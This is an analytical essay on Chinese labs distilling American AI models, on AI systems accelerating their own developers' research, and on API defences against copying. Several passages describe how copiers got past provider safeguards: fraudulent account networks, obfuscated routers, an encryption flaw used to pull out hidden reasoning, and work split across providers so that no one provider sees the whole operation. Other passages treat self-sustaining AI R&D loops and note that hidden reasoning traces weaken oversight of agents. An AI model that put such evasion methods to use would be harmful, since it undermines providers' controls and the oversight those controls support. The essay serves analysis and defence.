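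An exchange is one request and its reply, and many exchanges were not training examples for a student model. During ten days in June, Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in which Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, used Claude to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in the same period, most of them also for cleaning. Zhipu also had Claude grade answers, filter training data, and write tasks with solutions and tests. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's replies as their own. They saved at least some of those replies for training, but each request counts as an exchange whether or not they saved the reply.

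Zhipu also tried to teach its models cybersecurity skills before releasing GLM 5.3. Its researchers turned public records of software flaws into practice challenges, had another American lab's best model solve them, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions. They had first tried Anthropic's stronger Fable model but gave up because its safeguards spoiled the results. Because the solutions and the grades came from different companies' models, neither provider could have seen the whole operation from its own records.

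The accused labs have said little in detail. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported the June allegation (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). After American agencies repeated the charges in September, China's Ministry of Commerce called them groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

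The White House claimed that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, joking in reply that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. Lambert also thinks the timing makes it unlikely that Fable influenced K3. Two weeks might be enough to add some late fine-tuning data, but hardly enough to account for the model. The timing doesn't rule out that Moonshot learned from older Claude models, which Anthropic accused it of copying in February.

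### How much the copying contributed

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) call distillation the core of these labs' strategy, "not merely a supplement". They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which indicate what the labs took but not how much their models improved.

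Some details are also hard to accept as written. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the teachers of DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but R1 was first released in early 2025, months before either teacher. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, but they don't say so. Their list of models that Moonshot distilled includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can download.

Anthropic itself made a weaker claim in February, that the Chinese labs' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities from American models. In September it added that its own experiments had produced significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than the labs had collected. That finding is more relevant than a count of exchanges, but Anthropic hasn't published the size of the gains.

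In Interconnects, Lambert gives the most useful estimate of how much training data the February counts represent. If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected about 150 to 400 billion tokens. The fine-tuning dataset for Olmo 3 had 20 billion, so that would be enough to improve a model meaningfully. Lambert considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible and did not think distillation was crucial to any of the three labs.

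That judgement came before the larger counts. In two weeks of July, DeepSeek made about 80 times as many exchanges as Anthropic had reported in February. At Lambert's rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would be 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, although nobody knows how much of this was useful or new. In a later post, Lambert still argues that distillation is becoming less important, because RL now accounts for more of a model's final performance. Beren Millidge agrees that distillation is far from the main driver of Chinese progress.

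Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 into the Qwen models improved their MATH scores as much as multiplying their pretraining compute by a factor in the hundreds or more, but improved their GPQA scores only as much as a several-fold increase. Evidence from broader sets of tests also suggests a gain equivalent to a several-fold increase in compute. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, though distillation was only one part of its recipe. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5-mini just 56% of the time, though the mini model does worse on tests of factual recall.

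Epoch AI therefore guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap but doesn't close it. If distillation cut the compute a follower needed to a quarter, for instance, the follower would still need 2.5 times as much as it had. The gap is about tenfold or larger for some of the accused labs, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Distillation also lets a lab use another company's compute. The teacher model generates its answers on its provider's chips, so a lab that can't buy enough chips can buy tokens instead.

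ByteDance is a possible comparison. According to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rival models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result. But ByteDance is a very large company with a huge supply of video data, so its results can't show what a small lab would achieve under the same rule. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that an end to distillation would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent labs most.

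Labs can often train on work by human experts instead of another model's outputs. Western labs buy worked solutions from experts, and Millidge sees no reason why Chinese labs couldn't hire experts at home. Chinese labs use models mainly because models are much cheaper and less trouble. The best test of how much a rival's outputs help would be to train the same large model twice, once with those outputs and once without them, spending the money saved in the second run on human data. No lab has published such a comparison.

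### Catching up and moving ahead

A December 2025 analysis estimated the yearly fall in the least training compute needed to reach each of a range of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. Across the scores, the weighted average was 57× and the median was 16×, which means the compute needed halved every two to three months.

The results for individual levels ranged from 2× to almost 30,000× a year. The lowest figure is based on two models released five weeks apart. One critic thought Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 accounted for the result. Both used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later developers could easily match them with less. When the author removed them, the average fell only to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The critic withdrew that objection but still considered the method unreliable because the results varied enormously,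 and noted that newer models are more likely to be tuned for benchmarks.

The critic and the author disagreed less about the rate itself. The critic accepted that 3× was too low for catch-up and predicted a fall of about 13× over the following year for one level. The author also thought a fall of that size was quite likely.

If the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls 16× a year, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute could match today's frontier in about ten months (log 10 / log 16 = 0.83 years). At 3× a year, it would need just over two years. The leader keeps improving in the meantime, so the gap may never close even if the lab reaches today's frontier very quickly.

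Followers move quickly partly because they know the goal is reachable. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release, with little public information to work from. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and speculatively guesses that o1 took ten times as much. A follower can also compare its model with the leader's at every stage and, where it has access, collect answers from the leader's model.

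The leading lab has no stronger outside model to learn from when it tries to reach the next level of capability, and it has to pay for the experiments that fail. Losing access to rivals' outputs would therefore set a follower back much more than it would the leader. A leader can also withhold a model that rivals could learn from. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distill its Mythos models, which are not available to the general public. It can still train its own next models on the Mythos models' checked answers.

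## Using models to build their successors

A lab with no stronger model to learn from can still use its own best model for research. The model proposes a change to, say, the training data, writes the code, launches a small training run, reads the results and decides what to try next. It can also write tasks for reinforcement learning and grade other models' answers. The lab uses whatever works to build the next model, which then does the same jobs better.

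*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) includes a sample task that illustrates the work. The model receives about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, from 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese down to 12 million of Zulu. It has to choose 500 million tokens for training a small network, and its score is the network's average loss across the nine languages. In the example, the model begins with an equal share for every language and no filtering, as a baseline. A coding agent builds the selection, runs the training and reports the loss for each language. The model can then try removing spam or changing the shares until its 40 hours of chip time run out.

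A more capable model can choose better experiments, but it still has to wait for each one to finish, and an idea that works on one chip may fail on ten thousand. People still do much of the work of choosing problems, deciding whether a result is real and checking that the metric measures the right thing. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview said that the speed-up so far was concentrated in engineering more than in research judgment.

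### Code, research and the pace of progress

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out how much more research those engineers produce, in a note whose assumptions and conclusion some colleagues dispute. Suppose researchers used to spend a share β of their time coding, and AI helps them with nothing else. In the simplest economic model, if code output rises by a factor M, total output rises by

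U = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is about 2.8. This assumes an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1, meaning that code and other work can replace each other to a moderate degree. With a lower σ, extra code is of little use without more of the other work. Changing σ has little effect on the result.

| σ | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time then spent coding | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
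| 0.5 | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8.0× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07× |

If σ is low, researchers respond to faster coding by shifting time to other work, so code output can rise eightfold only if coding has become far more than eight times faster. If σ is high, they spend nearly all their time coding, and the extra hours account for part of the eightfold rise.

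The bigger uncertainty is how valuable the code is. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, Kwa's estimate drops to between 2.3× and 2.7×. If AI also writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, a rough figure from an earlier METR trial, the estimate drops to about 2×. Kwa's final estimate is 2.5×.

Surveys give a similar range, though self-reports can be unreliable. Respondents to a survey by METR (2026) typically said that AI tools tripled their speed but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's staff reported a median fourfold gain in output in March 2026. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises the questions of what the staff were asked and how long they spent answering. These questions matter because developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had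 made them about 20% slower. Inexperience with the tools explains part of that error, but Anthropic's staff are experienced with them.

More productive researchers don't speed up the whole research programme by the same factor, because research also needs compute. Kwa borrows a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

research pace = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Here, labour and compute are multiples of their earlier levels. If researchers produce 2.5 times as much and compute stays the same, the pace of progress rises only about 1.7 times. To double the pace, researchers would have to produce 3.5 times as much. A company could therefore write eight times as much code, produce 2.5 times as much research and progress 1.7 times as fast, all in the same quarter.

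### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Those figures are about effort, whereas METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether the models themselves were improving faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the study's design. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR put the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees into the study. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed Anthropic's internal figures on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work but did not pay METR.

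The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

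A faster rise in scores needn't come from AI doing research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration but thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025, when Anthropic's gains from reinforcement learning may have arrived. The 1.9 covers the whole period since October 2025, so it includes the effects of both AI and those other factors. If AI supplies 80% of the extra speed today, it alone would raise the pace from 1 to about 1.8, close to the 1.7 that Kwa's estimate implies. The agreement is encouraging, but both figures rest on guesses by people at METR.

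Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, with the stated aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, but the redactions leave the public with the weaker part of the case. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the METR team had not expected substantial acceleration, so they weren't reporting a result they had set out to find.

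Anthropic's statements about how much AI was speeding up research were close to METR's figure but gave a different impression. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. The public version said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, described it as more likely too high than too low, and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. It also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

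### Longer tasks and weaker judgment

Two weeks later, METR published a wider test of what public models can contribute to AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's time-horizon suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

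The estimate of the doubling time is more certain than the estimate of a one-week horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the trend to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, which changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a one-week horizon could be anywhere from about two to eleven working days.

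Models did much worse on tasks that depend on judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. No program can check whether a new research direction was a good choice, so reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work than to coding. Even experts' grades are noisy. Anthropic estimates that experienced researchers agree only 77% of the time with the answers in TASTE, its benchmark of 92 choices between pairs of AI safety research proposals.

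### How well models choose experiments

TasteVal measures a narrower kind of judgment, namely how well a model designs experiments and draws conclusions from them once someone else has picked the problem. To separate this from coding skill, Jaffe and Sherburn had the model under test, the "Researcher", only describe experiments and read the results, while a fixed coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 implemented the experiments. The 24 human experts used the same coding agent but had no AI help with the design. They had recent experience at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and before starting they spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the relevant field. Each attempt at one of the eight tasks had 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

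The compute multiplier compares how much chip time two researchers need to reach the same score. If an expert needs 40 hours and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 against the best expert attempt on each task, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost about $280 each, including chip time and the other agents, compared with about $9,100 for the experts' runs. Only about three experts attempted each task, though, so the model was compared with the best of those few rather than the best of 24.

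Multipliers doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. But when performance is measured by the quality of the best solution, regardless of speed, models have doubled their performance relative to the experts every 14.6 months, with no significant acceleration. Both trends can hold because improvement gets harder as a run goes on, so a model that reaches the expert's score in half the time may gain very little in the other half.

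The tasks also suit models because each has a clear score that the Researcher can check after every attempt. Real research often lacks such a score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop isn't statistically significant, and the experts never tried this harder version. The strongest experts measured how much results vary by chance and ignored gains smaller than that. The transcripts show that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated experiments to measure this variation.

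An AI-assisted check of 540 of the models' chosen solutions found none with a component new to the literature. Most of the better ones combined known methods. But the experts' solutions had no such component either, so on this evidence, models are no less inventive than good researchers with 40 hours and one chip. The benchmark can't show whether a model could invent something like the Transformer, which may account for most of the efficiency gain up to 2023.

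### When the loop would sustain itself

A lab that researches twice as fast doesn't necessarily keep accelerating, since new improvements get harder to find. Models of automated research express this with a number called r. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a common way to estimate it:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

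The inputs are the labour and computing power that go into finding better algorithms, and the growth rates are logarithmic. Suppose inputs grow 4× a year. If efficiency grows 3× a year,

r = log 3 / log 4 ≈ 0.8

and if efficiency grows 10× a year,

r = log 10 / log 4 ≈ 1.7

If AI does all the research and the lab's stock of chips stays fixed, r = 1 is the threshold between slowing and accelerating progress. Doubling efficiency lets the lab run twice as many AI researchers of the same quality, but each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. With r = 0.8, the next doubling needs 2.4 times as much research from a workforce only twice as large, so it takes 1.2 times as long, and progress continues but slows down. With r = 1.7, the next doubling needs only 1.5 times as much research, so it takes about three quarters as long as the last, and progress accelerates in what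 is called a software-only intelligence explosion. If the first doubling took six months, the second would take four and a half, and the whole infinite series would fit into about two years. Something would stop it before then, because efficiency can't rise forever, but it could rise a very long way first.

Current data don't show which side of the threshold the labs are on. Epoch AI's best guess was that efficiency improves 10× a year, with a range from 2× to 50×. At the same growth in inputs, that range gives an r between 0.5 and 2.8.

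### Whether researchers can replace compute

In the calculation above, all research inputs grew with the number of AI researchers. This overstates research input if experiments need a lot of compute and compute is fixed. With Greenblatt's weights, doubling the workforce raises total research input by a factor of only 2^0.55, or about 1.5. The threshold for r then rises from 1 to 1/0.55, or about 1.8, so even an r of 1.7 falls slightly short.

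Greenblatt's formula may itself overstate how much extra labour would speed up progress, because it sets no limit on how far labour can replace compute. Under the formula, a hundred times the labour on the same chips would multiply the pace by 12.6. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute were 0.5 instead of 1, with the same weights, no amount of labour could multiply the pace by more than 2.2, because researchers would soon have learned everything they could from the experiments their chips could run. The weights, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, are a rough judgement, and neither Kwa nor Davidson measures how easily a frontier lab could substitute labour for compute or the reverse.

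TasteVal offers some direct evidence that thinking can replace experiments. Opus 5.0 used chips more efficiently each time it was set to reason for longer. When Jaffe and Sherburn made it think for at least 200,000 tokens between experiments, or until the current one finished, it wrote down predictions in advance and set criteria for stopping failed runs. It then reached the same score with less chip time, an efficiency gain of 1.38×, but the total cost was 53% higher. The interval for the gain runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may be no gain. The test also covers only one chip running one experiment at a time. Good judgment might save more or less compute in a lab that runs many experiments in parallel on a large cluster.

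Better judgment matters a lot in models of the loop. Jaffe and Sherburn apply their trend to a model by Cunningham and colleagues in which progress sustains itself only if each extra point of capability on the Epoch index raises research effort by about 15%. Reported speed-ups suggest only about 9%. If gains in experimental judgment count as well, and AI runs the whole lab, the loop sustains itself across most of the range Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of research spending still goes to human researchers, the loop sustains itself in only half of that range. It doesn't sustain itself anywhere in the range once experiments take more than about 30% of spending, and Greenblatt gives compute a weight of 45%.

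Jaffe and Sherburn also put their figure into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model by Daniel Kokotajlo and others. This raises the probability that better research judgment alone sets off ever-faster progress from 51% to 88%. They call these results naive extrapolations, which is fair because the inputs come from eight easily scored tasks and less than a year of fast growth.

In practice compute grows, by Kwa's estimate about 3× a year, which raises the research pace by a factor of 1.6 a year even if labour doesn't change. A lab could therefore speed up considerably for several years even with r below the threshold. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

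### Scale dependence and Davidson's reply

Another objection is that the usual estimates of r are too high. Some methods save more compute as training runs grow, and labs have kept enlarging their runs. Davidson gives a hypothetical example in which a new design saves 1.1× at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4× at 10²⁵. If a lab discovers the design and then buys far more chips, the measured gain is close to 4×, and r looks high. During a software-only explosion, the lab would not be adding chips this way, so the same discovery would yield a much smaller gain.

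Davidson accepts this but thinks the correction is small, because companies probably compare each new model with one from a few months or a year earlier. In another example with invented numbers, a lab trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the measured gain is about 3.3×. To remove the effect of scale, the lab should use the 2026 methods to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, the same amount as the 2025 model. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the gain from methods alone is 2.5×.

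On a log scale, 2.5× is about three quarters of 3.3×. The same correction would lower an r of 1.7 to about 1.3, but would lower an r of 1.2 to below 1. The correction is much larger when an estimate spans many years of growing compute. In Forethought's calculation for 2017 to 2025, holding compute fixed cut the efficiency gain from 21,400× to 155×, about half as much on a log scale. That would lower an r of 1.7 to about 0.85. So Davidson's reply works for estimates based on successive models at one company, but is much weaker for those based on long historical trends. His reply also depends on a guess about how companies do the calculation. He asks them to publish the comparison at equal compute, which a lab could make by running its old and new methods whenever it trains a model.

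### The lab's own newest model

A lab can do all of this research without another company's model, but it needs a recent model of its own. In TasteVal, Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 and Opus 5.5 had 2.3, so the older model needed nearly three times the chip time for the same results. At the current trend, a model three months behind the frontier needs twice as much experimental compute as one at the frontier.

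The newest models are often unavailable to customers. According to Mowshowitz, counting recent internal models raises the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7, the figure in the company's Haiku system card, to METR's 1.9. Labs can also give their own models far more compute than customers would pay for.

Outsiders can still run a version of the loop. Jaffe and Sherburn, who don't work for Anthropic, used its best model to do research for under $300 a run. A rival lab could use the same model to help it catch up, and would lose that help if Anthropic denied it access. Anthropic would lose some revenue, but its own research agents would continue as before. To interrupt them, a control would have to restrict how Anthropic uses its newest model internally, or how many chips it has for the experiments.

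## API controls against copying a model

A developer that sells access to a model also gives customers outputs they can use to distil it. Refusing to sell access would prevent this, but the developer would lose the revenue. Most defences against copying therefore try to keep ordinary customers while making it hard to collect training data in bulk.

### Accounts and patterns of use

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. In February, Anthropic said it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters exploited most. Such checks make accounts harder to get, but copiers can replace the ones they lose because commercial resellers run large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers'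 requests.

A provider can also look for coordination, since a single request may look ordinary. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning, which a real analyst might send. An innocent explanation is much less likely when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Shared payment methods and synchronised timing also suggest coordination. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other labs and cloud providers, which should help against operations like Zhipu's that split the work between providers.

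OpenAI bans connected accounts together, at a rate of thousands to tens of thousands a week according to webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026). According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), OpenAI saw low-level activity from one campaign on 1 July, then counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. There were 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation. The campaign was much smaller than those Anthropic reported, but its operators were trying to extract hidden reasoning.

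OpenAI also changed its usage policy on 20 November, according to a Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). Customers may not use OpenAI's models to write, grade, rank or select training data for a competing model, even on someone else's behalf, and anyone who resells direct access needs approval in advance. OpenAI had previously told a House committee that DeepSeek employees evaded its restrictions through "obfuscated third-party routers", according to Just Security. The new policy gives OpenAI clearer grounds for closing accounts, but it won't deter many people who signed up under a false name.

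### Screening requests and hiding reasoning

Providers screen individual requests with classifiers, which are models trained to flag suspicious text. OpenAI describes its approach in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, and 日本時事新聞 gives the details. OpenAI uses examples of successful past attacks to train the model itself to refuse attempts to draw out its reasoning, while still answering ordinary requests for an explanation. One classifier checks inputs and another checks outputs, including the values that the model passes to outside tools, which could otherwise leak its reasoning. Attacks are hard to tell apart from legitimate requests because, as the industry body Frontier Model Forum points out, the common ways of eliciting reasoning all have benign uses too.

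OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hide their models' full reasoning traces and return only a summary with the final answer. But an agent on a long task needs its earlier reasoning at the next step, so an API may give the customer's software an encrypted copy to send back with the next request. The July campaign exploited a flaw that made it possible to move protected reasoning out of its original conversation. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw. In GPT-6.2, the API ties the reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If anyone changes an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that came after it.

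Many providers have also restricted access to token probabilities because these make a model easier to copy, as Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues note in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026).

A more experimental defence alters the model's answers. Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025, makes the teacher favour tokens that would harm a student trained on them. It also gives customers worse answers. Libon and colleagues report that it cuts the student's accuracy by about 40% when the teacher's falls by 20%. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues think that even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial product. They also found that the harm often doesn't last. After reinforcement learning, a small student trained on lightly or moderately altered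 answers did almost as well as one trained on unaltered answers. Only the strongest setting had a lasting effect, and it cut the teacher's performance by 86%.

### Reported results and their costs

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that new methods cut the data harvested from Claude by around 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the number of reasoning tokens extracted was "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". The methods include a two-stage classifier that recognises attempts to extract reasoning. Anthropic puts false positives, or legitimate requests blocked by mistake, at under 0.1%.

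Even a rate that low could be a nuisance for agents, which make many requests per task. If each request had an independent 0.1% chance of being blocked, an agent that made 200 requests would be blocked at least once about 18% of the time (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). In practice the mistakes are probably concentrated in certain kinds of software, so a few developers would notice them constantly while most never would. Anthropic also acknowledges that some developers had to change how their software works, and that customers pay even for requests it blocks.

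The reduction applies to Anthropic's own platform, according to 日本時事新聞. Resellers have also reached Claude through other companies' clouds, so some copying may have moved there. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it recognises, so the figures might not include methods that its classifiers missed.

OpenAI's figures come from a test rather than live traffic. Six kinds of attacking model tried to extract reasoning from the target. They saw only what an outside customer would see and changed tactics as the target responded. They extracted reasoning from an earlier request 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

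This is a large improvement, and an adaptive attacker is a much better test than a fixed list of prompts. But OpenAI changed the model and the safeguards together, so the test can't separate their effects. The average also doesn't show whether the remaining successes are scattered accidents, from which a copier would struggle to collect much, or come from one reliable method that a copier could repeat across thousands of accounts.

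Libon and colleagues argue that a claim about a defence means little unless it specifies how many queries the attacker can make, how many different prompts it has, and which API features it can use. In their own tests of antidistillation sampling, modest changes to these assumptions reversed the conclusion about whether the defence worked. OpenAI's attackers also had such limits, which may not apply to a lab with a large budget and months to experiment.

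The 日本時事新聞 report notes that OpenAI gave no false-positive rate. The clearest harm is to developers whose software edits an ongoing conversation. Many programs replace old messages with a summary or shorten a tool's results to save space. With the new models, such an edit discards the reasoning that came after the edited text, so the model has to reason again. This takes more time and money and can make the answer worse. OpenAI recommends adding to the history without rewriting it, or using its own tool for shortening conversations, which preserves the later reasoning.

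Hiding reasoning also reduces safety. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need them to supervise agents, because a trace often gives the first sign that an agent is going wrong. A summary will reveal some of these cases, but customers can't tell whether it left out a sentence that would have revealed a problem.

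### What hidden traces withhold

OpenAI also tested how much a copier loses by getting summaries instead of full traces. A teacher from its Astra class did programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. Two students started as the same model, but one trained on the summaries that customers can see and the other on the full traces. OpenAI then gave both a light round of RL and tested them on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browsers, and on SEC-bench Pro, another security test. 日本時事新聞 reports these scores for output budgets of about 520,000 and 16,000 tokens.

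| Stage and token budget | Test | Trained on summaries | Trained on exact traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL, larger budget | ExploitBench | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| Before RL, larger budget | SEC-bench Pro | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| After RL, larger budget | ExploitBench | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| After RL, larger budget | SEC-bench Pro | 30.6% | 38.4% |
| After RL, smaller budget | ExploitBench | 18.0% | 13.6% |

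With plenty of tokens, the student trained on exact traces scored 8 to 10 points higher after RL, which is substantial for a skill as dangerous as exploiting software. With few tokens, the student trained on summaries did better on ExploitBench, perhaps because the other student had learned to reason at length and ran out of tokens.

RL also made up for much of the disadvantage of training on summaries. On SEC-bench Pro, the summary student's score rose from about a ninth of the exact-trace student's to about four fifths. On both tests, the summary student scored higher after RL than the exact-trace student had before RL. On ExploitBench, however, the gap between the two students grew from 6.4 to 9.8 points. The comparison also can't show how much the student learned from the summaries, because that would require the original model's score after the same RL without distillation.

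Javaheri and colleagues were more pessimistic about hiding traces. They tested Claude, GPT and Gemini models and found that, after RL, a student trained on the data current APIs return can improve about as much as one trained on the full hidden traces. Their explanation is that distillation mainly widens the range of problems a student can solve at least once in many attempts, and RL then makes those occasional successes reliable. Rough training data may be good enough for the first step. Nearly all published tests of defences had stopped before RL, and would therefore overrate how well the defences work.

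The two results conflict less than they seem to. Javaheri and colleagues used students of at most 3 billion parameters for this kind of training and tested them on mathematics. OpenAI tested long security tasks, where the details of a trace may matter more, and applied only light RL. Neither result shows what would happen if a well-funded lab trained a large model with RL for months. I suspect such a lab would recover much of the difference but would need extra compute to do so.

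### Why a rival may not slow down

A 90% or 99% cut in extraction may still leave a useful amount of data. If a lab had been collecting a trillion tokens of reasoning, a 90% cut would leave it 100 billion and a 99% cut 10 billion. For comparison, Olmo 3's fine-tuning dataset has 20 billion tokens.

Ordinary answers also remain useful to a copier. *The Distillation Game* (2026) argues that limiting explicit reasoning traces doesn't solve the problem, because a student model can learn from much more than verbatim reasoning. A finished program or a worked legal argument is valuable as training data for much the same reasons that it is valuable to the customer. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a mathematical proof. Removing some of the steps would hinder a copier, but it would also hinder a researcher who needed the proof.

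New controls can't take back data that a lab already has. A dataset from July 2026 will lose value as models improve, but the lab can use it in any number of later training runs. A reseller that relays requests could also store both sides of each conversation and sell them. Anthropic has documented resold access but not the sale of stored conversations.

API controls cannot stop labs from copying a model indirectly, through an open-weight model distilled from it. If one lab distills Claude and publishes the weights, every other lab can train on the published model's outputs, including its full reasoning traces, without an Anthropic account. Each round of distillation loses some capability, but a defence still has to stop nearly all of the labs that publish their weights, because one is enough to supply the rest.

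### H.R. 8283 and sanctions

A provider can close a copier's accounts but can't do much to the lab behind them. A bill in the US House of Representatives, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283), would involve the government. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it on 15 April 2026, and a week later the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 0. The bill tracker Congress Docket showed no further action by early June. In November, OpenAI was still calling for a law that would let the government identify and sanction foreign copiers. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends in early January 2027.

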